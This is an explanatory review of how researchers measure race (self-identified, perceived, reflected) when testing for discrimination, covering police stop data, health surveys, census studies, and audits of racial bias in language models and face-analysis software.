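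Later results are mixed. The State of Michigan (2010) repeated the analysis as closely as it could with 2006 data from Michigan and Wisconsin, and apparently found no advantage. In a sample of 1,200 Latinos, Vargas, Sanchez and Kinlock found better health among those who thought others saw them as White, but the result depended on citizenship, national origin and whether respondents were born in the United States. People seen as White may also differ from others in wealth or family background, which could explain some of their better health.

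The word "usually" in the survey question covers many situations. Someone like Raquel might answer "Latina" with her colleagues in mind and "White" with strangers in mind. López, Vargas and colleagues (2015) therefore proposed asking about "street race", the race a person believes other Americans would take them to be when passing them on the street. Among 1,493 Latinos in a national survey, they found that those whose street race was White reported better health than the others. Street race suits a study of police stops or service in shops, but is less suitable for a study of telephone calls, where nobody sees the caller.

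Another approach is to measure the disagreement itself. Nicholas Vargas and Jared Kingsbury call it "racial identity contestation" when others see you as a race you do not identify with. Being misread may be stressful regardless of which race others see. In the health survey's 2004 to 2006 rounds, people who identified as White but thought others saw them differently had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting poorer health and 2.4 times the odds of reporting emotional symptoms.

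This complicates the results from Jones and colleagues, because every Hispanic person in their study who felt seen as White also had a contested identity. The 8.7-point difference therefore combines any benefit of being seen as White with any harm from being misread. If both effects are real, the benefit is larger than 8.7 points. The figures for White people don't isolate the harm, because White people who are misread also lose any advantage of being seen as White.

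Reflected race is most useful when people act on how they expect others to see them. A man who thinks that clinic staff will see him as Black and treat him badly may put off going. The staff have not seen him, so they have no observed race to record, and his self-identified race does not reveal how he expects them to see him. Similarly, someone who expects a video interview program to mark them down because of their looks may never apply, and an audit of the program's decisions covers only applicants.

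It is hard to infer the causes of unequal health care from how people think others see their race. In the 2004 survey, people from minorities who thought others saw them as White were more likely to have had preventive vaccinations, and less likely to report discrimination in health care, than those who thought others saw them as members of a minority. Doctors may have offered the second group fewer vaccinations, or people in that group may have avoided doctors because they expected unfair treatment. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who visited a doctor and what the doctor offered.

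Reflected race cannot prove how anyone else acted, because people can be wrong about what others see. Their belief can also result from how they were treated. If a receptionist is rude to someone, that person may decide that the receptionist saw them as Black and say so in a survey. The survey would then show a link between reflected race and bad treatment even if the receptionist was rude to everyone that day. Researchers could rule out this explanation by asking about reflected race before the visit, but to find out what race the receptionist saw, they would still have to ask the receptionist or run an experiment.

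## When should a test for discrimination use race as others see it?

As in the earlier housing example, a landlord can react only to the race he thinks a person is. A test for direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of their race, therefore needs the race that the decision-maker perceived. The Brazilian wage study took this from employers' records. Perceived race can be based on very little, such as the name on an email or on a CV that a language model screens, and it can be wrong. If a landlord rejects a White woman because he thinks she is Black, he has still discriminated by race, but a dataset of self-identified race would show only that he rejected a White applicant.

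The argument for using perceived race applies only when someone's perception of race causes the harm. A lender's software might reject people with little family wealth, and so turn away many Black applicants, without anyone forming a view of their race. The test then has no perceived race to record, and self-identified race is a better guide to who is harmed.

### Why California's police may not ask

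California's *AB 953* (2015) requires police to report the perceived race of everyone they stop. Officers must rely on their own observation and may not ask. San Francisco's other data standards use self-identification, but SF Digital Services, which publishes them, notes that the AB 953 standard differs because its purpose includes identifying bias. According to the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2016), the state's definition of profiling covers reliance on "actual or perceived race", so an officer can break the law by acting on a mistaken guess. The department's *Racial and Identity Profiling Act 2027 Report Analysis Preview* (2026) counts about 5.5 million stops in 2025.

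The police association PORAC objects in its *Withrow Original Analysis of CA Stop Data* that officers report what they perceived only after the stop has begun, so the data cannot show that race was the reason for the stop. This objection is good when an officer saw only the back of a car, but weaker for later actions such as a search, because by then the officer has usually seen the driver.

Comparing stops with the population is also difficult because stops are counted by the race officers perceive, while the population figures come from a census survey that households answer. The Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *2026 Report* (2026) finds that officers stopped people they perceived as Black 128 per cent more often than their share of the population would predict. The two measures usually agree for Black residents, so the mismatch could explain only a small part of this gap.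 It could explain much more of the gap for multiracial residents. *Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops* (Lofstrom, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) reports that multiracial people made up 3 per cent of Californians but 1 per cent of stops in 2019. Observers usually see multiracial people as belonging to one group, so these figures do not show that the police stop them less often.

Search rates avoid the problem because officers' perceptions define the groups for both the people stopped and the people searched. In almost 4 million stops by California's 15 largest agencies, Lofstrom and colleagues found that officers searched 20.5 per cent of people they perceived as Black and 8.2 per cent of those they perceived as White. Adjusting for traits such as perceived age and gender reduced the gap from 12.3 percentage points to 10.9, adjusting for the reason for the stop reduced it to 7.2, and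 adjusting for agency and location reduced it to 4.1. The last figure could overstate discrimination if officers had legitimate reasons for searches that the data leave out, or understate it if race influenced the reasons they gave for stopping people.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) reduces this uncertainty by combining two common tests. One compares how often officers search each group, and the other how often those searches find something illegal. Either test can mislead on its own. Officers might search one group more often because more of its members give them good grounds for suspicion. And if officers search everyone in either group whose chance of carrying contraband is above 10 per cent, searches will still succeed more often in a group where many people's chance is 90 per cent than in one where most are just above 10.

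Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the tests must be right if, among people with the same estimated chance of carrying contraband, the share who belong to a given group either only rises or only falls as that chance increases. Under this condition, if officers search a group more often and find contraband less often, they must be searching its members on weaker grounds. The condition held approximately in the data Gaebler and Goel checked. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. This result still depends on officers having recorded race honestly, which Lofstrom and colleagues note cannot be checked with the data.

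### How Texas troopers hid failed searches

In November 2015 the television station KXAN reported that Texas state troopers had recorded thousands of minority drivers as White. An account by the journalists' organisation IRE includes a man from Taiwan who said he looked nothing like a White man. The head of the state police told lawmakers that troopers could solve the problem by asking drivers their race (The Texas Tribune, 2015), a practice California forbids. Asking makes it harder for a trooper to falsify the record, but the record would no longer show what race the trooper saw.

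Luh (2022, *Not so black and white*) argues that some of the false entries were deliberate. Texas published search results by race, and a low success rate for Hispanic drivers could suggest that a trooper was searching them on weak grounds. Suppose a trooper searches 100 Hispanic drivers and finds contraband on 25 of them. If he records 25 of the failed searches as searches of White drivers, his success rate for Hispanic drivers rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Relabelling successful searches would not help him, and those cases are also more likely to reach court.

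Luh tested this with searches from 2010 to 2015. Nobody had recorded what troopers really saw, so Luh estimated which drivers were Hispanic, mainly from their surnames and home postcodes. Of the searched drivers estimated to be Hispanic, troopers had recorded about 26 per cent as another race. Troopers were 2.3 percentage points more likely to record drivers in this group as White when a search failed than when it succeeded. Estimating ethnicity from names produces many errors, but those errors should be about as common in failed searches as in successful ones, so they cannot easily explain the difference.

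The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since a successful search often leads to an arrest and more paperwork, which gives the trooper a chance to correct a mistake. Luh replies that the troopers with the largest differences between failed and successful searches made fewer mistakes overall, so they were not simply bad at judging race. This is weak evidence because the estimates for individual troopers are very noisy. A trooper who happened to make few mistakes after successful searches would look both more accurate and more biased in Luh's model. The published success rates gave troopers a clear motive to misreport race, but the pattern across all searches is better evidence that they did so than the scores of particular troopers.

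The false entries also distorted the test meant to detect bias. By recorded race, searches succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time for White drivers and 27.7 per cent for Hispanic drivers, a gap of about 10 points. With Luh's estimates of race, the gap was about 15 points. Among the quarter of troopers with the highest estimated bias, misreporting raised the recorded success rate for Hispanic drivers by about 6 points, enough to make these troopers look unbiased. If Californian officers misreported race in the same way, Gaebler and Goel's test would understate discrimination, because the false entries would lower the recorded search rate for Hispanic drivers as well as raise the success rate.

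### The same driver, seen as Hispanic and as White

Most tests for discrimination compare different people, who may differ in ways the data do not record. Gera and Pierson (2025), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, compared drivers with themselves, using state police records from Arizona, Colorado and Texas that let them follow a driver from one stop to the next. The Texas records start in 2016, after the misreporting came to light. The full dataset covers 6.1 million stops of 4.9 million drivers, according to their 2024 preprint, which has the same main results.

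Officers had recorded different races at different stops for 9 per cent of the roughly 805,000 drivers stopped more than once. Gera and Pierson studied the three-quarters of this 9 per cent who had been recorded as White at one stop and Hispanic at another.

| State | Drivers | Stops | Searched when seen as Hispanic (%) | Searched when seen as White (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 19,285 | 52,771 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
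| Colorado | 27,423 | 86,177 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Texas | 7,462 | 18,807 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| All three | 54,170 | 157,755 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

These rates could still mislead, because a driver whom officers usually saw as Hispanic counts more heavily in one column than in the other. Gera and Pierson therefore used a fixed-effects model:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βXᵢₜ + δrᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is 1 if officers searched driver i at stop t and 0 if not, and r is 1 if they recorded the driver as Hispanic and 0 if White. The term αᵢ is the driver's baseline, X holds the circumstances of the stop, such as its time and place, and ε is what the model leaves unexplained. The number of interest is δ, the change in the chance of a search when officers see the same driver as Hispanic instead of White.

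The estimated increase in the search rate was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.5. Officers searched these drivers in 1.7 per cent of stops on average, so the increase equals about 24 per cent of the average rate. The chance of arrest also rose by 0.4 percentage points in Arizona and Colorado, the two states with arrest data.

Officers can perceive the same driver's race differently for reasons unrelated to bias. They were about 6 percentage points more likely to record the same driver as Hispanic in a county whose Hispanic share was 10 percentage points higher, and counties also differ in how often their police search people. Individual officers also differ in how they record race and how often they search. Gera and Pierson's estimate stayed similar when they controlled for county, date, time of day and officer, and when they used models for yes-or-no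 outcomes.

The result depends heavily on Arizona, partly because the state supplied roughly three-quarters of the searches, judging by the rates in the table. The effect was 25 per cent of the average search rate without Texas and 26 per cent without Colorado, but it fell to 15 per cent without Arizona. If there were no real effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

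It was also hardest in Arizona to tell whether two stops involved the same person. Colorado's records include dates of birth and Texas's include full addresses, but in Arizona Gera and Pierson had to match drivers by name and by vehicle style and year. A father and son with the same name and a shared car would count as one driver. Gera and Pierson point out that such errors should make repeat stops look unusually common in Arizona, but they were less common there than in Colorado. This is only partly reassuring, because the same method fails to link the stops of anyone who changes cars, which makes repeat stops look rarer.

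It is also uncertain whether Texas troopers recorded race as they perceived it. Luh says that from late November 2015 the state required them to ask drivers their race, but the Texas Highway Patrol sent Gera and Pierson a manual with instructions for officers to use their "best judgement". If some troopers did ask, part of the Texas data is self-identified race. However, the main result barely changes when Texas is left out.

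### What counts as bias in this test?

Gera and Pierson do not try to control for everything that might justify a search. Suppose a driver behaves in a threatening way at one stop and not at another. This difference could produce their result only if officers were more likely both to search a threatening driver and to see that driver as Hispanic. Gera and Pierson argue that being more likely to see a threatening driver as Hispanic is itself a sign of bias, and that they therefore do not need to control for behaviour.

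The argument is convincing about bias in how officers perceive people, but less so about why they search them. An officer might see a driver as Hispanic because the driver seems threatening, yet search the driver because of the threat alone, and would have searched a White driver who behaved the same way. The officer's idea of Hispanic people would be prejudiced, but the search would not be a response to race. Similarly, if officers search people in work clothes more often and also tend to see them as Hispanic, the test cannot separate a reaction to ethnicity from a reaction to class.

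Officers may also decide on a driver's race after deciding to search. A search takes time and may reveal documents or lead to a conversation in Spanish, and the officer may then write "Hispanic" for someone who had first looked White. Arizona records how long each stop lasted, and the difference there was still 0.6 points after Gera and Pierson controlled for stop length. But stop length is only a rough guide to what the officer learned. Gera and Pierson think officers are more likely to judge race before deciding to search, because people judge race very quickly. They add that it would also be worrying if being searched made someone seem Hispanic.

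If perceived race leads to searches, officers are treating people unequally. But if a search affects how an officer perceives the driver's race, the officers' records make searches look more unequal than they are, as in the earlier example where misclassification alone created a gap. Officers could rule out this second possibility by recording a driver's race before deciding whether to search, or other people could judge the driver's race from video of the start of the stop.

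The estimate also applies only to drivers whom officers saw as Hispanic at some stops and White at others. Among all drivers in the data, officers searched 3.6 per cent of those they saw as Hispanic and 1.5 per cent of those they saw as White, a gap of 2.1 points. The driver-by-driver estimate is about a fifth of that gap, but bias could account for a different share. Officers may treat drivers who always look Hispanic to them differently from those who sometimes look White, and the data begin with the stop, so the estimate leaves out any bias in deciding whom to stop.

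### Should someone else judge the person's race?

If a decision can influence the decision-maker's record of race, a researcher can ask people who know nothing about the decision to judge race instead. But these people may not see what the decision-maker saw.

*Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (Colombe, Krumer and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with referees in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league. An earlier study, widely publicized in 2007, had found that referees in the men's league called more fouls on players of a different race. The 2025 paper examined how that news affected referees in a league with no evident bias. The WNBA's assignment of referees to games was unrelated to the number of Black players in the starting teams, so the same player faced different mixtures of referees more or less by chance.

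The researchers classified players and referees from photographs in three ways. Human raters judged whether each person was Black, a face-analysis program called FairFace did the same, and other software measured skin tone on a continuous scale. This let them test for reactions to racial category and to the difference in skin tone between player and referee.

Colombe and colleagues found no bias in almost 13,000 fouls from 2004 to 2006. In more than 17,000 fouls from 2007 to 2010, crews called fewer fouls on a player when more of the referees were of a different race, and when the difference in skin tone was larger. The researchers interpret this as overcorrection by referees who were anxious not to seem prejudiced. The pattern was gone in the data from 2011 to 2014. A test using data from only one of these periods would have given a misleading picture of the league.

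Measuring racial category and skin tone separately does not by itself show which one referees reacted to. People whom raters classify as Black usually have darker skin, so a reaction to either would correlate with both measures.

Airbnb also uses outside observers in Project Lighthouse, which it launched in the United States in 2020 with the civil rights group Color Of Change. The project measures whether guests' success in booking differs by perceived race, which an outside partner judges from their first names and profile photographs.

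The system also has to stop Airbnb from learning the perceived race of particular customers. According to the company's technical paper, it uses p-sensitive k-anonymity. At least k records must share every combination of identifying details, so nobody can use those details to single out one guest. But if everyone in a group had the same racial label, anyone who found the group would know the perceived race of every guest in it, so each group must also contain at least p different labels. Meeting both conditions can mean blurring details or changing some labels, which makes the data slightly less accurate.

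In a 2022 report, Airbnb said that guests whom outside observers perceived as White had succeeded in booking 94.1 per cent of the time in 2021, compared with 91.4 per cent for guests perceived as Black. Hosts' prejudice may not explain all of this 2.7-point gap, because guests also differ in ways such as how many reviews they have. Airbnb had also stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph before they accepted a booking, so the observers may have known more about a guest's appearance than the host did. Where they disagreed with the host about a guest's race, the gap would tend to understate any effect of the host's perception. Still, Airbnb could use the gap to decide what to change, and it responded partly by letting more guests book without a host's approval.

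### When no single observer causes the harm

Many decisions involve several people. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, studied child-protection investigators, whose reports affect whether a child goes into foster care. The investigators' labels differed from self-reported race for 8 to 9 per cent of Black and White children, and using those labels instead of self-reported race hid about 24 per cent of the unwarranted disparity in foster placements. If the investigators' perceptions were the only cause, the gap should have been smaller with self-reported race. It may have been larger because other people and circumstances also affect a case. Baron and colleagues found that staff had already discriminated when they screened the first calls about a family, before any investigator was involved.

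The effects of other people's perceptions can also last for generations. Abramitzky, Conway and colleagues (2026) studied these effects in *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone*, using American censuses from 1870 to 1940. In several of those years, enumerators classified African Americans as "Black" or, if they appeared to have mixed ancestry, "Mulatto", a term many people now find offensive. The researchers found 35,992 families in which enumerators had put brothers, or sisters, in different categories, then traced the children into later censuses. Siblings share a home, a neighbourhood and their parents' wealth, so comparing them helps separate the effect of a person's own perceived skin tone from that of family background.

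African American men whom enumerators had classified as Mulatto in childhood completed 0.9 more years of school and earned 13.6 per cent more than those classified as Black. About a third of these differences disappeared when Abramitzky and colleagues compared men who had grown up in the same area, and another third when they accounted for family characteristics such as the parents' literacy. The differences largely disappeared among brothers. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, a man's own perceived skin tone explained at most about 35 per cent of the income gap.

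Women classified as Black were 4.3 percentage points less likely to marry than their sisters classified as Mulatto, and their husbands had about half a year less schooling. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that darker-skinned women faced more discrimination when they looked for a husband. For men, racial category seems to have mattered much more than skin shade. White men earned 68.6 per cent more in 1940 than men who had been classified as Mulatto, which fits the American "one-drop" rule, under which anyone with known African ancestry counted as Black.

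Adukia, Hornbeck and colleagues (2025), in *The Social and Statistical Construction of Race*, found that enumerators in 1870 were more likely to classify people who were wealthier or could read as Mulatto, so the labels did not reflect skin tone alone. Comparing siblings removes the effect of family wealth, but an enumerator might still have judged a girl who attended school differently from a sister who did not. The differences in childhood schooling are therefore less reliable than those in marriage, which came years later. Random mistakes by enumerators could also have hidden a real difference between brothers, though they would presumably have weakened the results for sisters too.

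Abramitzky and colleagues do not conclude that men escaped the effects of colourism. Lighter-skinned people had often gained their freedom from slavery earlier and had more chance to learn skilled work, and their descendants inherited some of the advantage. A test based on how employers saw two brothers would have correctly found that those employers discriminated little by skin tone. But it would have missed how earlier employers and slaveholders had treated the brothers' parents and grandparents, because that treatment affected both brothers equally.

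## What does a language model respond to when it treats people differently by race?

A language model that reads a job application as text gets no photograph and, usually, no statement of the applicant's race. It may still get a name, a home address, membership of a Black student society, or sentences in a particular dialect. This resembles interaction-based observed race, in which an employer judges race from a surname or an accent. But an employer usually forms one impression of a person's race, while a model may respond to each cue differently. Deleting the name leaves the other cues in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after the identifying details were removed.

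### What a name signals

Most tests of language models copy an experiment on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names. Because the names were random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

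Bertrand and Mullainathan took the names from birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not read them as Black, even though both names were far more common among Black babies. They decided against signalling race through membership of a minority organisation, because membership might convey more than race. They acknowledged that they had assigned names, not race, so their result may not hold for Black people whose names are not distinctive.

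Names convey more than race too. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with various names. They read names typically given by less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn, as Black 91.8 per cent of the time, but names typically given by highly educated Black mothers, such as Nia, only 59.5 per cent of the time. Researchers who pick the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a less educated family.

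*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) found in five surveys with 11,530 respondents that Americans associate Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. Respondents still perceived a class difference between Black and White names when told how much education a person had, though the difference was much smaller for graduates of elite private universities. Bertrand and Mullainathan had argued that class did not explain their callback results, because a name's callback rate had little relation to the education of the mothers who typically chose it. But employers' assumptions about a name may differ from what birth records show about the people who use it. Philosophers disagree about whether such assumptions about class are part of the effect of race, but a name test changes perceived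 race and perceived class together.

### Name tests of models

Changing the name in a prompt is easy, so researchers have run millions of such tests, with mixed results. One audit reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found that models gave the least favourable advice when a name suggested a Black woman. Another found that models' hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names.

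More recent models often favour minority names in hiring. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short biographies that differed only in the first name. The models called people with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with White names, and the difference was in the same direction for all 19. But they called people with Black names self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the most closely watched form of bias and left other stereotypes in place. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test how training produced them.

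Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested the decisions models make about people. They used 48 fictional profiles with no hint of race or gender: 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. Each profile appeared under six names, coded as White, Black or Hispanic and as male or female. The model had to decide whether to advance, approve or escalate the case, and give it a score. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision. Others asked the model to reason first, to simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it wanted more information. Three models from Anthropic and one from Meta made 7,909 decisions. Each decision was a single reply made without tools, so the benchmark covers the kinds of decision an agent might make but doesn't test a whole agent at work.

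The models' scores were noisy. Claude Haiku, the main model, repeated its earlier score on only about a third of identical requests, and such noise can look like bias. Let Rₖ be the gap between the highest and lowest of k scores. If the names make no difference and the noise follows a bell curve, the average gaps for six scores and for two have the ratio:

E[R₆] / E[R₂] = 2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

The gap between the highest and lowest of six scores tends to be larger than the gap between two, even when the names have no effect. An earlier draft of the study reported substantial disparity because the gap across six names was about 2.4 times the gap between two identical runs, but almost all of that disparity came from comparing six scores with two.

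For the final version, Morla and colleagues shuffled the name labels within each profile 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would separate the groups' average scores as much as the real labels did. After correction for the number of tests, four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt showed a difference. All four were in hiring, and in each, White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0 per cent of profiles with White men's names and 64.6 per cent of those with Black women's names.

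The direction of the effect agrees with Törnberg's result on hireability, but it is uncertain. In a combination that narrowly missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest, by a wider margin of 4.5 points. With only five names per group, a reaction to particular names can look like a reaction to a group. The tests of lending and triage found no effect, though with 12 profiles each they could have missed a moderate one.

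Morla and colleagues also had ten volunteers and four models rate the 30 names without any profile attached. Both groups always identified the intended race. The volunteers read Black-coded names as lower in status in 56 per cent of ratings, and White-coded names in none. The models varied more in how they read the same names, with one reading 93 per cent of the Black-coded names as lower in status and another reading none that way.

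The volunteers rated Hispanic-coded names as belonging to people born abroad 95 per cent of the time, and never rated the other names that way. Morla and colleagues therefore do not attribute any result for Hispanic-coded names to race, because the model might be responding to presumed immigration. They treat the other gaps as responses to everything a name suggests. Class is unlikely to explain the low scores of White men's names, since it would normally count in their favour. Pronunciation might explain them, because the volunteers found these names harder to say than most. But White men's names still came last in three of the four combinations after the researchers removed the hard-to-pronounce surname Schroeder.

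### When dialect implies race

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared named race with implied race in 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used tweets in African American English and in standard American English, many of them translations of each other. A prompt presented a tweet and asked what a person who says such things tends to be like. The researchers then compared how probable the model made various adjectives. Leaving aside an adjustment for long words, a later study by Abdullah and Orji (2026), *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, writes the comparison as:

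q(adjective) = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard English)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 per cent after the dialect version and 1 per cent after the standard one, q is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A positive q means the dialect made the word more likely.

Hofmann and colleagues found that the adjectives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all favourable, such as "brilliant", when a prompt named the group, but all unfavourable, such as "lazy", when only the dialect implied race. They also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models preferred conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants convicted of murder, they preferred the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of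 cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures show the direction of the prejudice better than its likely effect on a real trial.

Hofmann and colleagues tested models on Appalachian English and on text with artificial noise, and found that a general tendency to mark down unusual spelling or grammar could not explain their results. They think the difference between named and implied race comes from training. Developers filter out openly racist text and use human feedback to discourage racist answers, but the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and standard English equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that training may add to the problem, because filters remove much African American English from the data and the systems that score a model's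 answers often give higher scores to standard English.

Abdullah and Orji tried to separate race from prestige. They gave ten models the same 260 statements in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, and asked about the speaker as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety that educated Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer.

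A general penalty for language associated with Black people cannot explain the good result for tenants. The bad result for roommates is hard to explain by a penalty for low-prestige English, but it might come from presumed foreignness, as with the Hispanic-coded names. The Nigerian versions may also exaggerate or miss features of how Nigerians write, because a language model produced them, although two native speakers checked them.

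### The same model, different cues

Törnberg's 19 models slightly favoured Black names, but when they judged texts in African American English, they called the writers hireable 30.5 percentage points less often than the writers of matching texts in standard English. All 19 models showed a gap in this direction. The dialect texts also lowered ratings of self-discipline by 14.8 points, more than twice the effect of a Black name. Some of the difference may be a response to informal writing, since the texts contained many dialect features at once and Törnberg did not include another dialect for comparison. Even so, an auditor who tested only names would have concluded that these models favour Black applicants.

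Language models can show more bias when a prompt names a group than when it only implies one. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that labelling the dialect increased bias against African American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) similarly found more bias when a prompt described people as dialect speakers than when it quoted their dialect. Neither result directly contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who named a race, not a dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans without training them to respond as favourably to the names of dialects.

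The most extensive comparison of racial cues is *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, chosen so that the right answer does not depend on race. They signalled race through a stored note with the user's name, a note stating the user's race, an earlier conversation with a Black or White user, or a translation into African American English.

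In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions that were larger than chance would explain. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues about 32 per cent of the time. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six combinations and names rarely did, but a cue that agrees with the majority is not necessarily the right one to use.

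The type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed the answer to each request, compared with the same request without a cue. These changes had an average correlation of 0.98 between Black and White cues of the same type, but 0.66 between different types of cue for the same race. For instance, much of the effect of adding a name is the same whether the name is Tyrone or a typically White one.

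The researchers also asked the models to state the user's race as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | OLMo 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.1 |
| African American English | 14.5 | 9.7 | 0 |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 4.7–11.2 | 8.6–35.6 | about 0 |
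| Earlier conversation | under 2 | under 2 | under 2 |

These rates are far below those in AgentFairBench, where four models recovered the intended race of every name. Its names included surnames, and its question was about the name alone. A model that can identify a name as Black when asked about it may still answer "unknown" or "White" when the name accompanies a question about weight loss.

When a model inferred a user's race, its advice usually followed that inference more closely than the race the researchers meant to signal. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by about $1,240 between inferred races, but by only about $240 between intended races. In this respect, inferred race is like observed race in a study of police stops. However, OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in the other models' answers.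 It may have responded directly to the wording without making any judgement of race. A model's answer to a question about race is also only rough evidence of what influenced its advice.

### From cues to people

A well-designed test of this kind shows that changing a cue changes a model's output. Working out how this affects people who identify as Black also requires knowing how many of them send the cue. Gaddis reports that only 18.9 per cent of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. Many Black Americans do not speak African American English, some people who speak it are not Black, and those who speak it may write job applications in standard English.

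Suppose, using Törnberg's figures, that 19 per cent of Black applicants have a distinctively Black name and gain 3.1 points from it, and that White applicants send neither cue. Names then raise the average for Black applicants by about 0.6 points (0.19 × 3.1). If writing in dialect lowers an applicant's result by 30.5 points, that gain disappears once about 2 per cent of Black applicants do it. The model could therefore favour or disadvantage Black applicants overall, depending on what share of them write in dialect, which nobody has measured. The calculation also assumes that the two effects add up, although a model might react differently to a Black name and dialect together.

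Laboratory prompts may also differ from real ones. Morla and colleagues cite a study in which instructions against bias reduced gaps in hiring with bare prompts but not with prompts that contained realistic detail.

Matched tests also miss harm that does not depend on a racial cue, as with the lender's software that rejects people with little family wealth. A model that gives weight to employment gaps or previous salaries could reject many Black applicants who have common names and write in standard English. Measuring this harm requires the model's decisions on real applications and the applicants' self-reported race. Estimating race from surnames instead would bring back a name cue and misclassify many of the people the name tests leave out.

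## Should image systems and medical devices be tested by race or by skin tone?

Programs that analyse photographs have access to a person's appearance, which language models lack when they read text. The best-known test of such programs, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), grouped people by skin type instead of race. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided race labels because racial categories vary between countries and change over time, and because people in the same category can look very different. A test on light-skinned Black Americans, for example, would reveal little about how a program handles dark-skinned ones. Skin type also mattered in practice because manufacturers often set cameras to suit lighter skin, which can leave darker faces poorly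 exposed.

About 80 per cent of the people in one existing test set, and about 86 per cent in another, had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave each face one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker". The table shows how often each product got the person's gender wrong.

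| Product | Darker women (%) | Darker men (%) | Lighter women (%) | Lighter men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The products' overall accuracy, between 88 and 94 per cent, had hidden these differences. The figures describe 2017 software that guessed gender, which is a different task from recognising a person. Hanna and colleagues credit the study with a marked shift in image research from racial categories to groups based on appearance.

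The study could not fully separate skin type from other features. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned politicians sat in African parliaments, and about 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned ones sat in Nordic parliaments, so comparing skin types mostly meant comparing Africans with northern Europeans. Buolamwini and Gebru also analysed South Africa alone, where the photographs were more uniform and both skin types were present. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in the South African sample and nobody else in it. Differences in photograph quality between countries cannot explain that result, but lighter- and darker-skinned South Africans also tend to differ in ancestry. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that face shape, or local ways of looking masculine or feminine, might be partly responsible.

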